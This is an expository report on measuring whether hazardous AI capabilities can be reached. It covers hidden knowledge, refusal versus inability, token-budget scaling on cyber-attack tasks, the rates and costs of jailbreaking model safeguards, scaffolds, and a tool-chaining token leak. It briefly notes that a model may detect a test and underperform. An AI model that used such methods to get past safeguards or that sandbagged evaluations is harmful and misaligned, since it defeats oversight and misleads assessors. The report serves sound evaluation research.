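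One of their questions to Gemma was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The six candidates, two right and four wrong, form eight pairs:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of producing it | Score when asked to check it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
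| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Production probability ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so *K* is 3/8. The checking score orders more pairs correctly, but it ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count as correct. The probe orders every pair correctly, although Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. But *K* measures only the order. The probe scored both right answers below 0.5, so someone who used it to accept or reject individual answers at a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected both.

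The probe beat the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its *K* was 40% higher in relative terms (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). These percentages compare two scores, so they do not mean that 40% of the models' knowledge is hidden.

In 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the hand-added right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. In 7.2% of questions, the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Luck is an unlikely explanation because, by the study's counts, the questions about spouses had an average of more than 200 distinct candidates each, so random scoring would rarely put the right one first.

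Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on questions that the model answers correctly by default. They drew the wrong answers from the model's own samples, so that the probe could not succeed just by rejecting implausible answers. They kept test questions out of the training set. For questions about marriages, they also excluded people who would have appeared on one side of a question in training and on the other in the test.

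Whether an attacker could use the 9% depends on whether they can supply the right answer for the probe to pick out. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It rose to 32.0% when they added the right answer to the list. An attacker who doesn't know the answer can add it only if the possible answers are few enough to try them all. Someone with an open-weight model could use a probe to score every bus manufacturer in a catalogue, but a chat user could not, and there is no catalogue of working plans for a complicated attack.

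### How much already shows in the output

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in a model's output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 candidate conclusions to logical arguments, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from the premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on forms of argument it had not been trained on.

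But the model also assigns scores to "yes" and "no" before it answers. The difference between them, the margin, had an AUC of 0.887 without a probe. The margin was larger for valid conclusions, but "yes" scored higher in all 1,200 cases, so the model always answered "yes". Moving the cut-off by a fixed amount raised accuracy to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, mostly by shifting the margins in the same way. In versions of the model with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than the margin's.

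The probe therefore revealed a real ability, and an ordinary user could have elicited most of it with four examples. An assessor who can see output probabilities should check them before concluding that a capability is hard to elicit.

A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, though, because it would shift the scores of all the candidates for a question together without changing their order, and *K* depends only on the order. Gekhman and colleagues also included the model's own checking score, which is close to the margin, among the external measures. Villuri and colleagues also raise an objection that is harder to answer, which is that earlier studies left open how much a probe could learn from the text of the answers alone. For example, a probe might favour a Polish surname for the spouse of a Polish politician, which would be partial knowledge at best. Both studies used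 models of at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones that worry assessors most.

### Recall failures in larger models

Researchers outside the companies that build the largest models usually can't record those models' internal activity. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) worked around this by using behaviour to measure whether a model had encoded a fact. They gave 13 models the passages leading up to 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, each about 116 words long on average. In one task the model completed the passage, and in the other it answered a question about it. They counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the model's answers on either task were right. This measure is dynamic evidence, unlike a probe.

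The test for counting a fact as known was harder. Without the passage, the model had to answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two questions followed the direction of the source and two reversed it. If the source states that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a reverse question would be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, leading models when the study ran, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet models at this level failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when answering directly, and 11–12% even when they could write out their reasoning first. Size helped mainly with encoding. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became a larger share of the errors.

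Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one successful task but doesn't count as known if a single question fails. Facts that fail recall can still be reached with some prompt, since every fact in this group is there because the model produced it when given the original passage. Someone who can supply the right context can reach these facts, but someone who asks a bare question may not.

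The gap between encoding and recall was largest for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Nearly every model also found reverse questions harder, but not when it could choose from a list of answers. If specialist technical knowledge follows the same pattern as these rare facts, a wrong answer to a plain question is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. But even the rare Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, so the pattern may not extend to obscure laboratory details.

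### Thinking and first-word cues

Thinking let reasoning models recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. It is surprising that thinking helps, because a question such as where a band first played requires no chain of logic. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why it does, using models whose reasoning could be switched on and off.

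Reasoning helps partly because it gives the model extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model was still more accurate than without reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. On the first set, performance peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. Reasoning also helps because the model recalls related facts that lead it to the answer. Without reasoning, the model answered incorrectly when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers put the first nine kings in the prompt. False facts can likewise lead the model to a wrong answer. On the first set, 41.4% of the reasoning texts whose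 facts were all correct led to a right answer, against 26.4% of those with at least one false fact.

By default, reasoning models do not recall as much of their stored knowledge as they can. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that recall improves when the prompt tells them to think step by step, an instruction they no longer need for mathematics.

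A much smaller hint can also work. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's answer with the first token of the correct one and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, only on questions whose answers had at least two tokens. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors in English. A random first token lowered accuracy.

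The hint gives away part of the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris. To separate guessing from recall, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer. They compared cases in which the model had originally considered the two tokens about equally likely. Four models showed a clear but modest preference for the correct start, continuing it more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases. Guessing from the hint alone would give about 50%. Searching for the right start without using the answer helped little, because the model was usually even more confident in its own wrong start.

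The models reached many of the same answers without a hint when they reasoned in writing. At least one of 16 reasoned attempts was right for 77% of the errors that the first token had corrected in Llama-3.1 8B, and for 62% in the 70B version. The user would still have to recognise the right attempt.

Given these results, an answer's absence from the samples in *Inside-Out* falls well short of showing that the model can't reach it. All 1,000 samples for a question came from one prompt, which asked for only the answer. If 1,000 independent samples all fail, the success rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but that bound applies only to the prompt used. More samples would have added little, since the last 200 added just 0.003 to the total probability covered for Mistral's answers about authors. Adding thinking, a related fact or a longer context may succeed where repeated sampling fails.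 The later experiments used other models, so their results can't be used to work out how many of the 9% would surface.

### From facts to skills

Breaking into a network requires planning, taking many correct actions in sequence, and responding to whatever goes wrong. A probe that identifies the manufacturer of a bus measures none of these abilities. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it completes all 50 only about 8% of the time. The success rate could be higher because an agent can notice a mistake and try again, but a test of isolated facts doesn't measure that ability either.

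Recognising a good answer differs from producing one. Gekhman and colleagues note that, for facts, a model may encode that an answer is wrong without encoding the right one. The gap is larger for skills, because a long plan has far more possible versions than a factual question has plausible answers. A probe that ranks finished plans correctly would show that the model can tell good plans from bad, but an attacker would still need a person or a model to write a good one.

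Villuri and colleagues' tasks are somewhat closer to a skill, since the model has to work out an answer. In one, an ant makes a series of moves on a grid, such as three units left and two up, and the model must judge whether a stated final position is correct. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the model could not identify them from the statement alone. Qwen3-0.6B again answered "yes" every time. With two or three moves, the probe had an AUC of 0.704 and the margin had one of 0.587, so the model had partly worked out the position. With four to six moves, the probe's AUC was only 0.581, and the researchers concluded that there was almost nothing to find.

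This null result is stronger evidence about what the model computes silently before it answers than about what it could do by writing down the ant's position after each move. A probe reads the model's activity at one moment, while a model that reasons in text or works through a scaffold spreads its work over thousands of tokens and can use each result in the next step. An assessor who finds no trace of a capability in a single reading may therefore well be wrong to conclude that it can't be reached.

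One result suggests that probing a model's internals can predict what elicitation will achieve. On the logic task, the probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly while Qwen3-0.6B itself answered "yes" to everything. When Villuri and colleagues later let the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens, its accuracy rose to 90.2%. The two figures are statistically indistinguishable, so an assessor could have predicted the model's eventual performance well from the probe's result alone. However, this is one synthetic task on a tiny model, and the agreement may be partly a coincidence, since reasoning probably adds new computation rather than just exposing a judgement already made. The state-copying experiment shows that probes can also predict which internal states will lead to a correct answer, but it too covers only narrow tasks with answers that researchers can check.

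To extend this approach to a hazardous skill, researchers would need labelled examples of good and bad steps, controls for surface features, and ideally a comparison model trained without data on the subject. They would also have to check that the probe's score tracks performance on whole tasks. Until then, a positive result is most useful for deciding what to try next. If a model distinguishes good steps from bad ones but doesn't produce the good ones itself, the assessor has a specific reason to try worked examples, longer reasoning or fine-tuning on that task.

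### How far researchers can explain a model

A full account of how a model works would do much more than a probe. Like a sound call graph, it could let an assessor show that nothing in the model supports a given skill. Two of the best-known teams working towards such an account have changed course. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly aimed to decompose models into understandable parts and explain how the parts interact. It now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models' internal activity in use.

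Both teams still see value in looking inside models. Lindsey argues that the need to do so is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. An assessor who reads only what such a model writes down could miss much of how it reached its answer.

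The tools for reading that hidden reasoning are improving. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, translates the activity at a middle layer into the concepts it represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version that more reliably picks up the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. With such a tool, an assessor might detect a reasoning step that a model never writes down. But the lens reads only the activity that a particular input produces, so it can miss a capability that no test input activates.

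## Testing with prompts and more computing time

Giving a model the task and seeing how far it gets is a more direct test than reading its internal activity. If the model fails, the assessor needs to know whether it refused or lacked the ability, and whether more attempts or more computing time would have changed the result. UK government tests have found that larger computing budgets turn many failures on hacking tasks into successes. A test that stops early can therefore miss a capability that an attacker with modest funds could reach.

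### Refusal and inability

When a model gives no useful answer to a question about a dangerous pathogen, it may have refused, a separate filter may have blocked the exchange, or the model may not know the answer. Filters can also block harmless questions. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are only close to dangerous ones, and it made this safety margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

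One answer can also contain both a refusal and an admission of inability, so *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the two separately. In some of the answers the paper describes, the model says it cannot carry out an action itself but still indicates how someone could do it. A tester who counted such an answer as a refusal would record safe behaviour where the model had given help.

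To tell refusal from inability, testers can run the same tasks, with the filters off, on a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse, such as the "helpful-only" o3 that Wallace and colleagues used. If this version succeeds where the public one refuses, the model has the capability and only the safeguards keep users from reaching it. If both versions fail, refusal doesn't explain the failure, and testers can try better prompts and larger computing budgets. The comparison assumes that the extra training changed little besides the model's willingness. Testers can check this by giving both versions harmless tasks of similar difficulty, on which they should score about the same.

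Without such a version, refusals can hide the answer completely. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed some of the weights from several models and measured which abilities remained. Some of the altered models refused almost every request on harmful subjects, even requests to recognise a harmful text or explain why it was harmful. The researchers had to get past this "refusal gate" before they could tell whether those abilities had survived. They also scored the answers for coherence, because a damaged model may fail simply because it can no longer write sensible text.

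### Separate scores for knowledge, refusal and harm

Testers outside the company usually have to work with the public version. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology through ordinary paid access. It measured knowledge with 3,773 multiple-choice questions. To measure refusal, which it calls defence, it used an automated attacker that pressed each model for five rounds in each of 298 scenarios. To measure harm, it used 200 open-ended technical questions and recorded how often each model answered and how usable the answers were. Another language model scored defence and harm from 0 to 100.

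| Model | Biology and chemistry questions right | Defence | Harm questions without an answer | Severity of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 78.2%, 75.7% | 89.9 | 14.0% | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.8%, 71.7% | 60.2 | 1.0% | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4%, 78.6% | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6%, 44.0% | 65.3 | 0.0% | 69.6 |

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same knowledge when scores are adjusted for question difficulty, and their answers are about equally usable, but their defence scores differ by nearly 30 points. Anyone who took refusals as a sign of inability would wrongly conclude that Claude Opus 4 was much less capable than DeepSeek-V3.

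Jin and colleagues also calculate expected harm per question by multiplying the share of questions a model answers by the severity of those answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 63.9, and the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 69.6. But of the 18% of questions that Opus 4.8 left unanswered, only 1 percentage point was visible refusals. The other 17 were empty replies, which they attribute to a filter outside the model. If the filter were absent and Opus 4.8 answered those questions as it answered the rest, its score would rise to 77.2. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on whether the actor faces the filter.

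The filter also makes the defence score harder to interpret. Opus 4.8 returned nothing in 78.6% of the turns, and FUSE scores an empty reply as a nearly perfect defence. The model scored 99.6 overall, but this would fall to 23.7 in the worst case, where scenarios with only empty replies count as zero. It scored 98.5 in the 57 scenarios without any empty replies, so the model itself defended very well when its replies were visible.

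FUSE does not fully separate refusal from ignorance, because its knowledge test counts an empty reply as wrong. Opus 4.8 scored lower in biology than the older Opus 4.5, which got 84.7% right. Opus 4.8 may have known less, or the filter may have blocked more of the questions. Most of the questions test background science, and only 304 concern specific hazards.

The severity scores are better for ranking models than for judging absolute danger, because the scoring model put answers in roughly the same order as three human experts but scored them 18.4 points higher on average. FUSE scores severity only when a model answers, so finding out what a model that refuses could do still requires a version trained not to refuse.

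### Success and the computing budget

A model that makes a full attempt at a task may still fail because the test ends too soon. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on an answer, and testers often measure it in tokens. An agent uses tokens to plan, run commands, read the results and correct its mistakes, and many tests stop it after a fixed number of tokens.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to find out how much these limits hide. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes runs of up to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens spent:

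```
success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)
```

Here *b* is the gain from each doubling of the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 percentage points. Each further gain of that size takes twice as many tokens as the one before. The rule can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

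Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Individual runs at the 50-million limit were inexpensive, costing around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The total cost becomes large when an evaluator repeats many runs on many tasks to estimate a success rate, which an attacker with one target does not need to do.

AISI also built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when the budget was raised from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. The 59% is almost certainly a relative increase in the steps completed, because 59% of the 32 steps would be 19 extra steps. That would have raised the average of the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 9.8 steps to about 29, far above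 the best single run of 22. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get the gain.

Newer models have since completed all 32 steps of the attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks. The simulated network is easier to attack than a real target in some ways, because nobody defends it and the attacker starts with a foothold inside.

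### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

AI models' hacking performance may improve unusually strongly with extra computing time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares hacking with other subjects. It covers 12 models in total, combining new tests of six models on five public benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) with AISI's existing data from two hacking benchmarks.

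On the five public benchmarks, each model ran ten times on every task. In five of those runs, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and when the record of its work grew too long, it replaced the earlier parts with a summary. A run ended when the tokens ran out, when feedback confirmed that the model had succeeded, or when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

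| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain over the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
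| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software are small partly because testers in that field already allow generous budgets.

McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. By that standard, all ten models tested on AISI's 71 short hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the 32-step attack, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stalled at a low level, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

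AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this. Letting models submit further answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 when they did not. Someone planning laboratory work gets feedback slowly, so large gains from extra computing in hacking are poor evidence of similar gains in biology. The effect varies even within computer security. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger computing budgets raised success on offensive exercises but did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive one, in which agents investigate attacks.

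Test results depend on how testers divide the tokens as well as how many they allow. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, but this was not a firm limit. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same 10 million tokens among ten separate runs and counted the best result, the share of conversations passing a set mark rose from 50.1% to 78.4%. A user without the doctors' marking scheme would still have to pick the best of the ten answers.

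The newest models sometimes do better with one long run than with several short ones. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but that beyond a certain point, which varied by agent and task, starting a new attempt helped more than extending the old one. An assessor looking for the limit of a model's ability therefore has to try both long runs and repeated attempts.

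*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) takes a curve that flattens below 100% as a sign that a larger budget will not solve the remaining tasks. The HealthBench result shows that this inference is safe only for the way of using the budget that produced the curve. *Benchmarks as Software* also compared two scaffolds for OpenAI's models and found that most of the gap in their scores disappeared when the tasks had a longer time limit, because the lower-scoring scaffold was mainly slower.

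### The measured rate of progress

The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI tracks hacking ability with a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The best models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the horizon doubles every 67 to 91 days with the smaller budget and every 40 to 50 days with the larger one.

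AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models have improved most on these tasks. Newer models also gain more from each extra token.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. When AISI described the set of tasks earlier in 2026, the longest took an expert 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is probably longer than any task in the test. AISI has good reason to keep the smaller limit in its long-running series, because it keeps models comparable. Without it, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. But that limit may be far below what an attacker would use, and a judgment about whether a capability can be reached has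 to be based on the attacker's budget.

### Repeated attempts

Trying again is the simplest way to spend more effort. The calculation made earlier for a 1% chance works for any probability *p* and any number *k* of independent attempts:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

The security company Gray Swan tests how often attacks get past models' safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks through. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, these small rates would add up quickly:

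| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 200 | 94% | More than 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, and the true figures could be much lower or higher. One reason is that some requests are easier to get through than others. Suppose one request in ten has a 14% chance of getting through on each attempt and the other nine have none. The average is still 1.4%, but someone who picks a request at random and tries it 50 times succeeds only about 10% of the time, because nine requests in ten never work. When the chances differ between requests, the formula overstates how often repeating a single request succeeds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats repeated tries at one request separately from attempts that each use a new, randomly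 chosen request, since the average rate is enough to predict success only in the second case.

Attackers also learn from their failures, which can raise their chance of success on later attempts. And some attackers are far better than others. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, 94% of people would succeed within 100 messages, but only 1,179 participants, or 26%, ever succeeded. Differences in skill probably explain much of the gap, though some people may have sent only a few messages, and some models were much harder to break than others.

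Models can also get stuck repeating the same answer. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback, between 92% and 100% of the runs on four of the five public benchmarks ended for this reason. A hundred tries within one such run may include only a few different answers.

The rate can change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that a model can respond differently to the same biology prompts on different days. Most models' scores were steady between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A company can also suspend an account that keeps sending dangerous requests, which would end the attempts early.

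### Safeguard failures and useful answers

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful question may still not give a useful answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Llama 2-7B, 50 harmful questions 100 times each, without disguising them. By one common measure, which counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, repeated asking succeeded on all 50 questions. Another language model, instructed to check whether the answers were specific and convincing, found successes on only 25. Many of the other responses were incoherent or irrelevant.

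The gap can be even wider. One type of attack had a success rate of 96.0% when measured by searching for refusal phrases, but 2.7% under the stricter check. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request. Even the stricter check did not test whether the instructions would work, so a confident but wrong answer could pass it.

Scoring errors matter more when there are many attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of useless responses, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 useless responses. An evaluator who reports the best of many attempts should therefore have a relevant expert read the responses that passed.

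To turn Gray Swan's rates into a chance of getting competent help, an assessor also needs to know how often an answer is correct and useful once the safeguards have failed. Suppose, for illustration, that the figure is 10%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% per attempt then becomes 0.14%, and the chance over 50 independent attempts falls from 51% to about 7%. The attacker would also have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. If the model knows the subject well, the figure might be far above 10%, and the chance would be much closer to 51%. Tests on a version of the model that does not refuse can measure this figure.

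### Comparing the curve with the actor's budget

Because a single score depends so heavily on effort, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success as a curve plotted against budget. The assessor can then compare the largest budget tested with the budget the actor could obtain.

The actor in the working definition's example has $500. At AISI's average of $10 for a run of 50 million tokens, that buys about 50 runs, or 2.5 billion tokens. An evaluator who made five runs of 2.5 million tokens would have used 12.5 million, or 1/200 of what the actor could use. If the score was still rising with more tokens when the test stopped, it is only a lower bound, and the test doesn't support a "not reachable" verdict at the actor's budget.

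If the actor's budget lies inside the tested range, the assessor can read the success rate off the curve. If the curve flattens well before that budget, both for long runs and for separate attempts, the case for "not reachable" is stronger but not conclusive. The model may detect a test and underperform, succeed too rarely to show up in the sample, or encode a right answer that it never gives. The number of runs also matters, because five failures in five independent runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

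Extending the curve past the last measurement is risky. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of large runs from small ones, but *When Agents Slow Down* found that gains eventually shrink even on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line could overstate what a very large budget would achieve. It could also miss tasks that no run can finish below a certain number of tokens, such as the 32-step attack.

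The actor's budget also has to cover breaking the model's safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI measures the strength of safeguards by how much it costs to break them. It broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks it tried. An actor with $500 could break the safeguards of either of the first two models and have money left for the task itself. The results don't set an upper limit on the cost of breaking the other two, because a better-funded attacker might try something that FAR.AI did not.

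Irregular suggests measuring a task's cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when budgets are very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget per run grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a good estimate of what a success would cost a sensible attacker, who would abandon hopeless runs early. As token prices fall, the same sum buys more tokens, so an assessor who sets the budget in dollars has to revisit their conclusion even if the model hasn't changed.

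Published results often lack the information needed for this comparison. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report scores on the five public benchmarks, and found that 42 didn't state a token limit and 57 didn't state a cost limit. A low score from such a source can't support a "not reachable" verdict for any particular actor, because readers can't tell how much effort the evaluator made.

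## Testing with tools and several models together

A larger token budget helps an agent only if its scaffold uses the extra tokens well. The scaffold can also do parts of the job that the model does badly or not at all, such as checking results or dividing the work among several copies of the model. An assessor who tests the model in one weak scaffold may therefore miss a capability that an attacker could reach with a better scaffold. Tools also give the agent new powers, such as access to passwords, which an assessor can trace through the code much as in an ordinary program.

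### What a scaffold can supply

A way for a model to check its work is one of the most valuable things a scaffold can add. *SWE-Test* (2026) measures the effect with 60 tasks from 16 real C and C++ programs. In each task, an agent has to write an input that makes the program take a particular branch, which is a step towards finding vulnerabilities. Seven models attempted the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, with and without a tool that reported how close an input had come to reaching the branch. The tool raised the average success rate from 19.3% to 36.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved from 8.3% to 35.0%, but Qwen3.8-Max improved only from half the tasks to 55.0%.

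Memory and tools also improve performance. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who began with a scaffold that could only run shell commands and had software improve it. On a standard set of programming tasks, long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 percentage points and better tools by 3.3. The rewritten standing instructions, used alone, lowered it by 2.3 points.

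*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared a simple loop with two scaffolds that separate planning from acting, on tasks for a general assistant. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks by 28 points, or by 14 if runs interrupted by a software fault count as failures. Some of this difference may come from the tools, because the simple loop had a web browser while the other two had web search and a text editor.

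In extreme cases, nearly all of a system's capability comes from the scaffold. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a model with only 1.2 billion parameters found all nine bugs that researchers had planted in an application. The model ran inside their full pipeline, which included hand-written starting points and a search for suspicious code patterns. Without those aids, it found none. This was one small target, so the result is weak evidence of how the pipeline would do elsewhere. But an attacker who had that pipeline could find those bugs, even though the model is weak by itself.

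The assessor therefore has to test the whole system that the actor could put together, and the resulting score applies only to that system. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how consistent rankings on nine benchmarks would be if someone repeated the tests under different conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rankings of particular model-and-scaffold pairs scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even infinitely many more tasks of the same kind would raise the scores for model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the uncertainty comes mainly from testing too few scaffolds.

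### Tracing what an agent's tools permit

A model chooses a tool by its written description and normally never sees the code, which may not match. A tool described as a weather forecast could also read a file of passwords and send it to a stranger every time the model checks the weather. In *ACaM*, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) ignore the descriptions and work out from the code what each part of an agent can read, write and trigger.

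Their example is an agent with two tools that share a store of data called `STATE`:

```
get_news:    puts its access token in STATE, then fetches headlines
sync_prefs:  sends everything in STATE to a preferences server
```

Each tool looks harmless, but together they send the token to a server that has no need for it.

ACaM first builds a graph of the agent's parts and the channels that carry data between them, such as files, network connections and shared memory. It labels each channel public, internal or secret. It then records 19 properties of each part, such as whether the part reads a secret, starts another program or runs model-written code. All but one of these properties are yes, no or unknown. Static analysis determines whatever can be established from the code alone. A language model handles questions about meaning, such as whether a condition in the code checks the user's privileges,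 but it can't change the answers from static analysis.

Some answers depend on another part of the agent, so ACaM records a condition and resolves it later:

| Property | `get_news` | `sync_prefs` by itself | `sync_prefs` in this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a secret | Yes | Only if `get_news` stores one | Yes |
| May leak a secret | No | Only if `get_news` stores one | Yes |

The answer to whether `get_news` leaks the token is "no", because it sends the token only to the news service that issued it. If a condition never resolves, the answer becomes "unknown".

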